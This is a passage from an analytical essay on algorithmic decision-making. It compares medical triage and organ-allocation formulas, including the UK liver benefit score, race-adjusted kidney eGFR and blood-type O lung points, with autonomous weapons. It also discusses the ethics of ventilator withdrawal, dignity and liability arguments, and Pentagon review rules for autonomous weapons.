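| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time when the system did.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a human approver helps. Suppose a machine is right in 900 cases out of 1,000 and a very experienced reader has the final say. She gets 82.3% of the 900 right, or about 741, and 45.5% of the other 100, or about 46. Her total is about 787, compared with 900 for the machine alone. She improves the result only if the machine is right less than about 72% of the time. Reading mammograms is not triage, and a real machine's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the ones researchers planted. But the calculation shows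 that adding a human to a good machine can make the decisions worse.

An approver could still be worth having, because the rare mistakes she catches may be the most serious. She would probably catch more if she recorded her own opinion before seeing the machine's. Germany's Section 5c similarly required two doctors to examine each patient independently. An approver who has 102 seconds and sees the machine's answer first is closer to the operator "reflexively pressing a button", and an officer who approves targets suggested by software runs the same risk.

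### Two objections that cover both triage and weapons

The military ethicist Shannon French, in *War and Technology*, questions whether data should decide who lives and who dies, and wants a human in the loop for both triage and targeting. Much of her case rests on automation bias. She quotes research on flight planning in which 40% of pilots thought less, or not at all, about an uncertain problem once they had a computer's solution, and followed its mistaken advice. She also cites a study in which senior medical staff tended to trust their own judgment over an AI system's, while less experienced doctors deferred to it, which fits the pattern in Cologne. She adds that differences in rank and experience within an army could ease or worsen the problem.

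French rejects a simple comparison of error rates. She argues that a triage system that made fewer mistakes than medics would still be unethical to use if it consistently underestimated the chances of one race or sex. Because this objection is about outcomes, engineers could answer it with a system that made fewer errors and spread them evenly across groups. Medics and nurses would have to meet the same standard, and the Californian figures suggest that many would not.

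French also considers whether software could spare medics from moral injury, the lasting harm people suffer when they act against their own conscience, by making the worst choices for them. She doubts that this would work, because medics who followed the machine and lost a patient could still wonder whether they should have overruled it.

French tells the story of a US Marine colonel in Somalia in 1992. Three enemy tanks on the edge of a poor town turned their turrets towards his unit, and his men and his superiors urged him to fire. He hesitated, the hatches opened, and children who had been playing inside climbed out. French asks how much harder it would have been to wait if a targeting system had firmly identified the tanks as urgent targets. The question is a good one, but we cannot tell from one story how often hesitation saves children and how often it gets soldiers killed.

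Her most practical proposal is that software should show soldiers facts and leave the conclusions to them. She sees a moral difference between software that reports where three men are and what they are doing, and software that labels them 59% likely to be hostile. A triage system could likewise show a patient's oxygen level and blood pressure without assigning a colour. That would reduce the temptation to defer to it, but would also give up much of the speed and consistency that make triage software attractive.

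Some of French's doubts about the technology are out of date. She agreed with another writer that nobody was close to being able to field an AI triage system, but nurses in Istanbul used one on 6,000 patients in 2024. Her example of a classifier that mistook a turtle for a rifle dates from the 2010s. However, her argument about deference does not depend on AI performing badly, since people are more likely to stop checking a machine that is usually right.

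In *Triage 4.0* (2021), the complexity scientist Dirk Helbing and his co-authors accept that large collections of health data can bring more accurate diagnoses, better treatment and lower costs. But they warn that the side effects may be terrible, and they reject handing decisions about death to machines, in hospitals as well as in war. In the subtitle, they refer to "death algorithms" and ask whether data-driven medicine is still compatible with the constitution.

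This view is close to the intrinsic claim, so better results from Boston or Mount Sinai would not refute it. Anyone who holds it has to accept that some patients may die who would have lived if a machine had chosen. They also have to explain why a paper protocol is acceptable but software is not, since software applying New York's rule would make nearly the same decisions as the triage officer.

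## What has organ allocation shown about algorithms in daily use?

Software already ranks patients for scarce organs every day, so transplant services, unlike hospitals with unused pandemic protocols, know which patients their formulas favoured and which died waiting. In three cases, one British and two American, a formula put some group of patients at a disadvantage. One formula was corrected less than seven months after it came into use, but the correction of another was unfinished after more than seven years.

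### How the British liver score works

Until 2018, a donated liver in the UK went to the transplant centre serving the donor's area, and doctors there chose the patient they thought needed it most, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. On 20 March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme, which offers livers from donors who died of brain injuries to named patients anywhere in the country.

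The planners first had to choose an aim, and the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes the three they considered. Ranking by need puts the sickest patients first. Ranking by utility favours those who will live longest with the new liver, and ranking by benefit favours those who will gain the most extra days of life from it. A working group recommended ranking by benefit in November 2014.

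The Transplant Benefit Score is a patient's predicted survival with the particular liver on offer minus their predicted survival without a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 inputs about the patient, such as age, disease and blood results, and six about the donor, so a patient's score changes with each liver. Both predictions stop at five years, so the score cannot exceed about 1,826 days.

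When a liver becomes available, patients whose own livers have suddenly failed come first, followed by several other priority groups. Most livers then go through these steps:

- The software picks one of two lists at random. There is a 90% chance that it picks the list for chronic liver disease and liver cancer, and a 10% chance that it picks the list for less common problems, which runs on waiting time.
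- On the main list, it leaves out everyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg.
- It ranks the rest by score, to five decimal places, and breaks any tie by registration number.
- Staff offer the liver to the first patient's transplant centre, which has 45 minutes to answer.

The surgeon may refuse the liver but may not give it to another of her patients, because it goes to the next name on the list. Surgeons often refuse. Over seven and a half years, 4,910 livers were offered to named patients, who received 2,598 of them, about half, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. One patient had 34 offers. These surgeons are not approving offers by reflex, perhaps because they have to put the liver into a patient they know and live with the result.

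Doctors still choose who receives a liver from a donor who died when their heart stopped beating. Those livers go to the nearest centre and made up about a quarter of the transplants in the same period.

The formula belongs to NHS Blood and Transplant. Its Liver Advisory Group writes the policy, a clinical governance group approves it, and the medical director and senior managers make the final decision on changes.

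### Why younger patients waited longer

Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that the gap grew to 156 days under the scheme.

Researchers explained the gap in 2024 by calculating scores for 1,808 patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit. The older and younger patients were equally sick by the standard British measure of liver disease, but their scores were very different:

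| Median prediction | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The models predicted that the older patients would die much sooner without a transplant, and that the two groups would live about equally long with one. The second prediction is partly a result of the five-year limit. Suppose a 30-year-old would live two years without a transplant and 30 years with one, and a 65-year-old would live six months without one and eight years with one. The younger patient would gain 28 years and the older one seven and a half. But the score counts only the first five years, so the younger patient's gain is scored as three years and the older one's as four and a half, and the older patient gets the liver.

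Planners imposed the limit because they lacked longer-term data when they set up the scheme. In a joint statement of April 2025, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked NHS Blood and Transplant to reconsider the limit. They also wanted experts to review the algorithm, because the weight it gives each factor was unclear.

Patients with some diagnoses also fared badly. The organisations mentioned an "unintended consequence" for patients with liver cancer and asked whether NHS Blood and Transplant's attempt to correct it had worked. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease typically diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties. These patients tend to wait longer, and the score takes no account of what waiting is like. One patient who received a liver at 46 described an itch so severe that sleep was almost impossible.

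The organisations therefore want the scheme to count quality of life. New York's ventilator guidelines forbid counting it, in order to protect disabled patients, but liver patients want their suffering to move them up the list.

Doctors still allocate some livers themselves. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to the official review in September 2025, calls these livers a lifeline for some of its members. Doctors could use them to help patients whom the score had left waiting.

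### How long the liver corrections took

NHS Blood and Transplant's own statisticians were the first to notice unexpected results, when they tried to update the score with newer data, according to its *Updating the Estimates Used to Calculate the Estimated Transplant Benefit Score* (2021). The cause was the choice of which years' patients the model used as its baseline. The advisory group agreed on a change in spring 2021, and updated estimates went live about 18 months later, on 4 October 2022.

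In March 2023, outside doctors Attia, Rowe and colleagues criticised the score in *The Lancet* in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. That November, the *Financial Times* reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, had found out by accident that an algorithm would decide whether she got a liver. Her liver doctors lacked basic knowledge of the algorithm, according to *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, a commentary by AI researchers published on AI Snake Oil.

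A full review followed. Its draft recommendations, as PSC Support describes them, include a score based on need, no use of age as an unadjusted factor, an appeals process and a tool that lets people calculate scores. The charity also complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made. The review had finished by December 2025, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025) named Ian Rowe, a co-author of the *Lancet* letter, as one of two people who would lead the changes.

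The younger patients' losses have to be weighed against the lives the scheme saved. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, and that patients lived longer after joining the list. The longer-term record is less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, a period that includes the pandemic, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%.

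The scheme has also had an ordinary software failure. On 11 September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change to the liver scheme that altered patients' rankings. Staff removed the change eight days later. Nobody had decided to rank those patients differently, and a printed triage chart cannot change by accident in this way.

### Black kidney patients in the United States

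American doctors usually measure kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, which is calculated from the amount of creatinine in the blood. A lower eGFR means worse kidney function. To allow for Black patients' higher average creatinine, laboratories reported two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. The result for Black patients was about 16% to 18% higher, according to the medical news site HCPLive.

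Because of that difference, a patient could lose years of waiting time. Kidney patients start to build up waiting time, which counts towards getting a transplant, when their eGFR falls to 20 or they begin dialysis. A white woman with an eGFR of 18 would qualify at once. A Black woman with the same blood test would have an eGFR of about 21 and would have to wait until her kidneys got worse.

The SOFA score does not adjust for race and errs in the opposite direction from the kidney formula, making Black patients look sicker than they are. Both errors lowered Black patients' priority, because ventilator protocols favour patients with better chances of survival, while the kidney list gives priority to those whose kidneys failed earlier.

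The problem came to light through a long argument among doctors about using race in medicine, not through checks of the transplant list. In 2021 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a formula without race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for sharing organs, banned the old calculations in June 2022, but the ban did not restore waiting time to people who had already lost it.

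On 5 December 2022 the OPTN's board voted unanimously to restore that waiting time, according to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. From 5 January 2023 every kidney programme had to find the Black patients on its list who should have qualified earlier and apply to correct their dates. Programmes had until 3 January 2024 to finish, according to the *Implementation notice* (2023) from UNOS, the contractor that ran the network. Programmes also had to tell all their listed patients about the review, so patients did not have to discover the error themselves.

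The Associated Press reported in spring 2024 that more than 14,000 Black patients had gained waiting time, an average of about two years each. At one transplant centre, 25 of the 46 Black adults on the active list qualified. The race adjustment had been in use for about two decades before the medical societies' recommendation, and the programmes' deadline for correcting waiting times came some two and a half years after it. The correction did nothing for people who had died in the meantime or whose doctors had never put them on the list. HCPLive has since reported that transplant rates among Black patients on the list are falling, so other obstacles remain.

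### Lungs and blood type O

On 9 March 2023 the OPTN began ranking lung patients by a new Composite Allocation Score. The old score, from 2005, combined a patient's risk of dying within a year on the waiting list with their chance of surviving a year after transplant, and gave the risk of dying twice the weight, according to MDedge's *Replacing the Lung Allocation Score*. The new score adds points for patients who are hard to match because of their blood type, height or immune system, and for children and past organ donors.

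Type O patients can generally accept only type O lungs, which patients of any other blood type can also accept. Unless type O patients get enough extra points, they lose these lungs to people who have other options.

The planners simulated the new rules before adopting them, but their simulation didn't check for incompatible blood types. In effect, simulated type O patients could receive lungs that would have harmed them in reality, so they seemed to need little help. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* explains that the software that matched real patients did make the check. No one got the wrong lungs, but type O patients got fewer transplants than expected.

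Routine monitoring in the first months revealed the shortfall, and by July the OPTN had traced it to the simulation. The OPTN took public comments from 24 August to 7 September, and its board approved new points on 22 September (OPTN, *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, 2023). The points took effect on 27 September, 202 days after the launch. Type O patients now get 5 points, type B 2.2382, type A 0.3032 and type AB none. Transplants for type O patients then rose, but the change could not help patients who had already died.

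In October 2024, after the new points were introduced, researchers at the Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University still found significant inequity by blood type and height, Medical Laboratory Observer (2024) reports. They proposed scoring patients by how many compatible lungs are likely to become available for someone of their blood type and height.

### Changes to oversight in 2025 and 2026

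In Britain, a government steering group on the use of donated organs closed in December 2025, and its work passed to the health department, NHS England, NHS Blood and Transplant and individual hospital trusts. A new National Transplant Clinical Panel, set up at about the same time, meets every two months to assess quality and review emerging concerns. NHS Blood and Transplant has also recruited patients to each organ's advisory group and changed the rules so that meetings are valid only if patients are present.

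American officials have focused on the organisations that find donors and recover organs. On 5 August 2026 the federal health department began to decertify Network for Hope, which serves Kentucky and parts of three neighbouring states. Officials cited persistent failures in evaluating donors and reviewing incidents (Vikram, 2026, *HHS Begins Decertifying Organ Donation Group Over Safety Failures*). The organisation disputes the findings and plans to appeal. A Florida judge has also allowed a new federal rule that would remove poorly performing groups. Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* warns that the rule could cause more turmoil.

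The case against Network for Hope is about how people treated possible donors. A better formula for ranking recipients would not have prevented it.

### What made correction possible

Five conditions let people find and fix these errors, and the weaker a condition was, the slower the correction tended to be.

- **Recorded inputs.** British centres must regularly send in fresh data on every patient on the main list. In the United States, old laboratory results let kidney programmes work out when a patient should have qualified years before.
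- **Known outcomes.** Registries record who gets an organ, who dies waiting and how long recipients live. The record has a gap, since nobody can observe how long a transplant recipient would have lived without the organ. That half of the liver score always remains a prediction. Armies may struggle to record outcomes at all.
- **A public formula.** Anyone can look up the lung points to four decimal places. The liver scheme publishes its list of inputs, but patients and even their doctors struggled to see how it combined them.
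- **Outside researchers.** Doctors with no duty to defend the liver scheme showed what it did to younger patients. The lung error is an exception, because the network's own monitoring caught it.
- **An authority able to amend the formula.** The OPTN's board changed the lung points within five days of its vote. NHS Blood and Transplant had the same power over the liver score, but PSC Support blames slow changes partly on inadequate computer systems.

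Having a surgeon approve each transplant did little to expose these errors. A surgeon who accepts a liver for a man of 65 correctly judges that he is sick and the organ is suitable, but she does not see the woman of 30 at another hospital who was passed over, or the hundreds of similar choices that would show a pattern.

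## Does what is acceptable in triage carry over to killing?

The patient groups that criticised the British liver score wanted a better score. They did not ask NHS Blood and Transplant to stop ranking patients by formula, although some patients die because of their place in the ranking. If a hospital may let a formula settle who lives, someone who holds the intrinsic claim has to explain why an army may not. The challenge can be put as an argument:

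1. Some patients die because a triage protocol ranks them below others by formula.
2. A fair and reasonably accurate protocol does not wrong those patients.
3. If it were wrong in itself to let a formula settle whether someone dies, the protocol would wrong them.
4. So it is not wrong in itself to let a formula settle whether someone dies.
5. The dignity and reasons arguments condemn autonomous weapons because a formula, and no person, settles who dies.
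6. So those arguments fail, and anything wrong with autonomous weapons must lie elsewhere, for instance in their mistakes.

Helbing, who rejects "death algorithms" in hospitals as well as in war, would probably reject premise 2. Most people accept fair triage, so for them the weak point is the move from hospitals to war, because a method that is acceptable in one setting can be wrong in another. New York's lottery was a fair way to choose between Ben, Carmen and Dev, but a judge who drew lots to decide which of two defendants to convict would wrong the loser, even if the loser happened to be guilty. The argument therefore fails if killing differs from rationing in a way that makes it wrong to use a formula.

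### Is taking a ventilator away a kind of killing?

Most people think killing is worse than failing to rescue. Disconnecting Carmen so that Dev could have her ventilator looks like both.

*On the ethics of withholding and withdrawing medical treatment* sets out the case for calling it killing to withdraw a ventilator. Stopping a cancer patient's chemotherapy has no immediate effect on his life, but switching off the ventilator of someone who cannot breathe directly causes his death.

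Cameron, Savulescu and Wilkinson (2020), in *Is withdrawing treatment really more problematic than withholding treatment?*, argue that there is no ethically relevant difference between stopping a treatment and never starting it. They add that discouraging doctors from withdrawing ventilators could make them reluctant to connect some patients at all. Schuster gives two examples that make the physical act look unimportant. A doctor who gives up mouth-to-mouth resuscitation has clearly only stopped helping. An engineer could also build a ventilator that switched off unless somebody pressed a button every hour, so doctors could end treatment by doing nothing. It would be strange if the ventilator's design determined whether they had killed the patient.

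According to *Palliative care in the intensive care unit*, most bioethicists and legal scholars see no difference between withholding and withdrawing treatment, because the intention in both cases is to avoid a disproportionate burden. This consensus is about treatment that no longer helps the patient, so it cannot settle Carmen's case. Her ventilator was not a disproportionate burden to her, and staff took it away for Dev's sake.

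Schuster does not think the act of disconnecting is decisive either, but he still concludes that the doctor should not do it. He compares a patient on a ventilator to a shipwrecked passenger who has found a place in a lifeboat. The patient and his family have stopped looking for another hospital because they trust that he has a place in this one.

One answer is that a ventilator is a shared resource lent to each patient, so the hospital may take it back when someone else has a much stronger claim. This is easier to justify if the patient knew the terms, and *Prioritising ‘already-scarce’ intensive care unit resources in the midst of COVID-19*, an article on South Africa, advises doctors to present ventilation from the start as a "time-limited therapeutic trial". That would remove some of the reliance that troubles Schuster, although a person fighting for breath cannot realistically refuse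 the terms. Members of the public in *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation* generally accepted moving a ventilator away from a patient who was not improving much if it might save someone else, but some thought it unfair to take it from a person who had already met the criteria.

The dispute over patients' own ventilators is a good test of the loan view. A 2009 report by the US Institute of Medicine recorded that the World Health Organization wanted to include long-term ventilator users in triage with everyone else. The Veterans Health Administration found defensible arguments on both sides and chose to protect these users. Reynolds, Guidry-Grimes and Savin (2020), in *Against Personal Ventilator Reallocation*, argue that taking such a ventilator is "a direct assault on their bodily and social integrity". The user needs the machine for the rest of her life, and it is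 part of who she is to herself and others, so seizing it would be something like seizing an organ.

They think legal ownership does not matter, since many users rent or borrow their ventilators. But they accept that if the same woman falls ill and needs a more powerful hospital ventilator, she must go through triage for it like anyone else.

A patient has a claim to her own ventilator before any triage begins, but she has no such claim to the hospital's. That is the difference between taking away one machine and taking away the other, since she could die without either and staff would disconnect both in the same way.

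A triage formula allocates something no patient yet has a right to, such as the hospital's last ventilator. A weapon's formula is used to kill people, who have a right not to be killed that does not depend on how many others want to live. People who defend ex post triage mostly argue that it is not killing, so their approval is no evidence that killing by formula is acceptable.

Triage and killing also differ in purpose. If Carmen unexpectedly breathed on her own, her doctors would be delighted and Dev would still have his ventilator, whereas an attack on a soldier has failed if the soldier survives unhurt.

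None of this yet shows that a person must make the decision. A stronger right requires a stronger justification, and someone could write a stricter formula to reflect that.

### Could anyone accept a targeting rule in advance?

Patients can accept a triage rule before they fall ill because it may one day save them, but a target gains nothing from the rule that selects him. Civilians near the target might gain from it, however, according to *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015).

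They start with a population of 20 million in which each person has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying from some danger, and compare four ways to reduce it:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
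| H | 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it does so by making a million people five times less safe than they were, and they could reasonably refuse it. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer, and H would be fairer still.

Simpson and Müller argue that a sufficiently accurate autonomous weapon would be like G, because the attacker's soldiers would face no risk and enemy civilians would face less risk than they would from human soldiers. H is unavailable, because no technology could share the remaining risk equally between the two sides. Similarly, villagers in a valley that floods could accept a dam that might burst, because they would be less likely to drown than before.

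Simpson and Müller set two conditions. The weapon must put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. Total risk is what matters to a civilian, so a more accurate weapon would fail if it led to enough extra attacks. If the weapon made war itself more likely, the right comparison would be with peace, and they admit that this objection is serious.

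Soldiers are harder to bring into the agreement, because the weapon is meant for them. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, argue that soldiers could not accept it at all. Their reasoning runs as follows:

- Killing an enemy soldier does not wrong him if he has given up his right not to be attacked, as each side's soldiers do in return for the same permission.
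- A person can give up such a right only to someone able to bear duties, who understands what a life is worth.
- A machine cannot understand this, because it has no life of its own to value and no death to fear.
- A commander cannot pass his own permission on to a machine, just as an accountant whose client lets him read her papers may not send them to another firm.
- So an autonomous weapon wrongs even the enemy soldiers whom a human could lawfully kill.

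This gives a reason why it matters who decides, which the contrast between rescue and killing did not. It also explains why triage is different, because a patient has no right to the last ventilator and so no one needs his permission to deny it to him.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, the enemy soldier may not need to grant the machine anything, because he could grant the opposing commander permission to attack him by any lawful means, including the machine. Skerker and colleagues concede this for simple weapons, which they regard as tools with which a person kills. Second, their objection applies only to machines sophisticated enough to take over targeting, so it applies less to a weapon the more that weapon resembles a triage protocol, with a short fixed rule that people wrote and understand.

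The other weakness is that a soldier might want to make the bargain. If a machine recognised surrender more reliably than a frightened young soldier does, many soldiers would rather surrender to the machine. Skerker and colleagues would answer that a soldier can't grant this permission even if he wants to. That answer is consistent, but in this case it would leave him with a right that makes him less safe.

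### Patients lose to scarcity, targets to what they are

At the Pittsburgh hospital, Ben went without a ventilator only because there were just two. An army needs a different sort of reason to kill someone. The person must be liable to attack, meaning he has lost his right not to be killed. On the traditional view, soldiers on both sides are liable. Simpson and Müller contrast this with a newer view that soldiers fighting for a just cause are not liable.

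Liability helps the case for weapons in one way. If using a formula to decide Ben's fate did not wrong him, even though he was innocent, it is hard to see why using one should wrong an enemy soldier who has no right to be spared. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* describes the clearest example, an unmanned fighter that attacks only aircraft in airspace closed to civilian traffic. Aircrews there can surrender only by bailing out, so nobody in an enemy aircraft can complain of being a target. People decide who is liable before they launch the weapon.

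In a town, the weapon's formula would also have to determine who is liable to attack. Every patient competing for New York's ventilators needs one, so a triage score can at worst put them in the wrong order, but a weapon can attack someone who should never have been a target. A person can also stop being liable in a second, as when a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands. And if liability depends on whether his country's cause is just, no sensor could detect it, though soldiers are rarely in a position to judge that either.

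The judge who drew lots was wrong because the lottery had nothing to do with guilt. A targeting rule can avoid that fault if it selects people for what they are doing, such as firing a mortar. A rule that selects men of a certain age in a certain district has the same fault, however well age and district predict who is a fighter.

### What happens when nobody can tell

A hospital with one free ventilator and two patients who need it must give it to one of them, even if nobody knows who has the better chance, because leaving it idle would help neither. Even a weak score is therefore useful, such as Hermsen and colleagues' formula, which ranks 38 in 100 pairs of patients in the wrong order. A weapon that was wrong that often about whether a man was a fighter would be indefensible, because it could hold its fire.

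The default in triage is to treat everyone, while the default for a weapon is not to shoot, and doubt should count in favour of the person targeted. So a mistake in triage usually gives a treatment to one sick person instead of another, while a mistake in targeting harms someone who was not in danger from any shortage.

This also means that weapons have to meet a much higher standard of accuracy. Heller quotes a sample rule under which a weapon fires when a camera image matches a stored one with a probability above 95%. Even with a threshold that sounds this strict, a weapon could attack more civilians than fighters. For example, if 1,000 people cross a square and 20 of them are fighters, a weapon that recognises 95% of fighters and mistakes 5% of civilians for fighters would attack 19 fighters and 49 civilians.

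In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood starts from Arkin's point that a robot need not protect itself, and concludes that machines should meet a stricter standard of restraint than soldiers do. An army could, for example, expect a robot to walk up to an armed stranger and see what he is doing. Wood also uses the point to argue against lethal autonomous weapons. If robots are as accurate and expendable as claimed, they will seldom need to kill anyone, and the law of war forbids unnecessary suffering. He would allow autonomous weapons that do not kill.

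Wood grants his opponents' predictions for the sake of argument, but real robots may be less accurate and easier to destroy than they predict. Holding fire can also lead to deaths when the weapon is defending people. If a ship's gun waits too long to fire at an incoming missile, the crew can die. Such cases are closer to triage, because somebody may die whatever the weapon does.

### How much of the dignity argument is left?

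Heyns wanted a human being to consider each killing afresh. If triage is acceptable, this requirement cannot apply to every decision that results in a death, because New York's triage officer works from a score and never considers Carmen as a person.

Heyns's followers could limit the principle to killing, and the right not to be killed gives them a reason to do so. But they would then face Heller's objection about artillery. That objection also applies to weapons such as the Mark 46 torpedo, which has been in service since the early 1960s and homes in on any submarine within range. The demand for fresh consideration of each victim therefore fails.

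Another version concerns the attitude an army expresses by using the weapon. Kahn imagines a university that sends an autonomous robot to clear vermin from a derelict building, and nobody minds. If an army sends a robot to clear enemy soldiers from a building, the army may seem to regard them as vermin, even if the robot kills exactly the people a soldier would have killed.

Nothing in medicine refutes this version, because ranking patients by formula does not suggest that they are vermin. Carmen's doctors kept caring for her after they took away her ventilator, and the rule that ranked her was meant to save people like her.

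Simpson and Müller reply that what counts as contempt depends on convention. They expect people to grow used to robots in war as they grew used to artillery, and they compare today's discomfort to early reluctance to use supermarket self-checkouts. They may be right about how people will feel, but people can also grow used to being treated with contempt, so the prediction does not settle whether they should grow used to robots in war.

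Kahn's own reply is stronger. He imagines an officer who must capture a position and can send either troops who are likely to attack civilians or a highly accurate autonomous weapon. Even if using the weapon shows contempt for the enemy soldiers, Kahn thinks protecting the civilians matters more to human dignity than sparing the soldiers that contempt.

The charge of contempt still holds, but saving enough lives could outweigh it. The argument that soldiers cannot give a machine permission to kill them also holds, and is less vulnerable to the comparison with triage, but it applies only to weapons sophisticated enough to count as more than tools. Neither argument supports banning every autonomous weapon regardless of the consequences.

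### How much of the reasons argument is left?

The argument from reasons began with a racist soldier who kills only lawful targets. Suppose a triage officer hates old people and is glad when Dev gets the ventilator instead of Ben, but applied the Pittsburgh tie-breaker correctly. The hospital should replace him, since he may cheat next time. Ben still has no complaint about the decision, because the reasons that justify it come from the protocol, not from the officer. Ben would therefore lose nothing if software replaced the officer.

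This counts against the claim that whatever does the killing must have reasons of its own. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped develop that argument, also point out that a machine that cannot act for good reasons cannot act for bad ones either, so if most soldiers kill from evil motives, people who care about motives should welcome the machines. Heller also quotes the original paper's remark that cutting civilian casualties from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override the objection.

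There is still a difference, however, because in triage somebody has a reason that applies to each patient who loses out. Ben went without a ventilator because Dev was as likely to survive and was 26 years younger. That reason can be disputed, but it is about Ben. A commander who sends a weapon against a category of people has a comparable reason only if belonging to the category is itself grounds for killing someone. Firing a mortar at the commander's troops is grounds for killing a man, but being of fighting age and in the district is only grounds for suspecting him.

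People must still have a sufficient reason for each death that their rule will cause. They can meet this requirement without a human approving each shot if they define the targets narrowly enough, but having a human fire the weapon does not guarantee that they meet it.

### Does triage need someone who can explain it?

Another way to resist the argument from triage is to deny that a protocol alone was ever acceptable. On this view, patients can accept being ranked only because a person tells them the result, gives the reason and listens to them.

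Asaro, whom Skerker and colleagues quote, describes due process as a right to question whether a rule fits the case and to appeal to "informed human rationality and understanding". The same idea lies behind the Pittsburgh rule that staff explain the decision to the family before withdrawing treatment. If Dev's relatives know that the scan after his stroke belonged to another patient, they need to be able to tell someone before his treatment ends.

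A defender of automation can reply that the person who explains a decision need not be the one who makes it. In New York the triage officer never meets the patient and the treating doctor breaks the news, so software could replace the officer without changing that conversation. This reply works only if somebody can act on what the family says. A doctor who can explain the score but cannot get anyone to look at the scan again can sympathize with the family but not protect them.

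War makes the requirement much harder to meet. A sniper does not explain himself to the man he is about to shoot, so a hearing before the attack cannot be what separates soldiers from machines. But some targets do get something like a hearing. A soldier at a checkpoint can shout a warning, watch the driver's reaction and lower his rifle when he sees children in the back seat. The driver has then shown the soldier that the rule did not fit the case, while the soldier could still act on it.

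## Could autonomous weapons be tested, audited and answered for as triage rules are?

If a machine kills a driver at a checkpoint, he cannot appeal, but investigators can still find out why, and the army can change the rule the machine followed. Transplant services corrected their formulas in this way, after some patients had lost out. Armies also have lawyers who review new weapons, planners who estimate how many civilians an attack will harm, and investigators who look into deaths afterwards.

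### Reviewing a weapon before soldiers get it

Article 36 of the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. States need not publish their reviews, and no international body checks them. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

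A rifle does not choose targets, so its review can end when troops receive it. An autonomous weapon's choice of targets can change after that, so reviewers have to predict how its software will behave in places they have never seen.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) adds a second review by senior officials. It keeps the rule about "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

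Senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops can use it. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times, joined by the head of research at the first review and the head of acquisition at the second. At the first, they check that the design takes account of risks to people who are not targets, and that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, will stop or ask for instructions. At the second, they check the test results, the operators' training and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in use. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.

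An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithm, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. A similar requirement might have made New York reconsider its 48-hour limit when COVID-19 arrived, since the limit was written with influenza in mind.

The directive has large exceptions. Weapons that defend ships, bases or vehicles against sudden attack need no senior review if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review of any weapon "in cases of urgent military need".

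The directive's standard for errors is also looser than Simpson and Müller's, which was the lowest risk the technology allows. It requires only that unintended attacks stay at "acceptable levels" that still let the mission succeed.

Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a weapon, from indirect control, which is justified trust in how the weapon will perform. The senior review provides indirect control, but its value depends on how strictly officials apply it, and little about that is public. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the waiver a significant loophole, reported that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to need a review, or any such weapon had received a waiver.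 DefenseScoop (2023) reported that by October 2023 officials were declining to discuss which weapons they had reviewed or would review.

Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and to report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The defence law for 2026 also requires notice of each waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it and how long it will last, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. These notices and reports let committee members check the Pentagon's work, but outside researchers cannot count on seeing them.

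### A directive under revision

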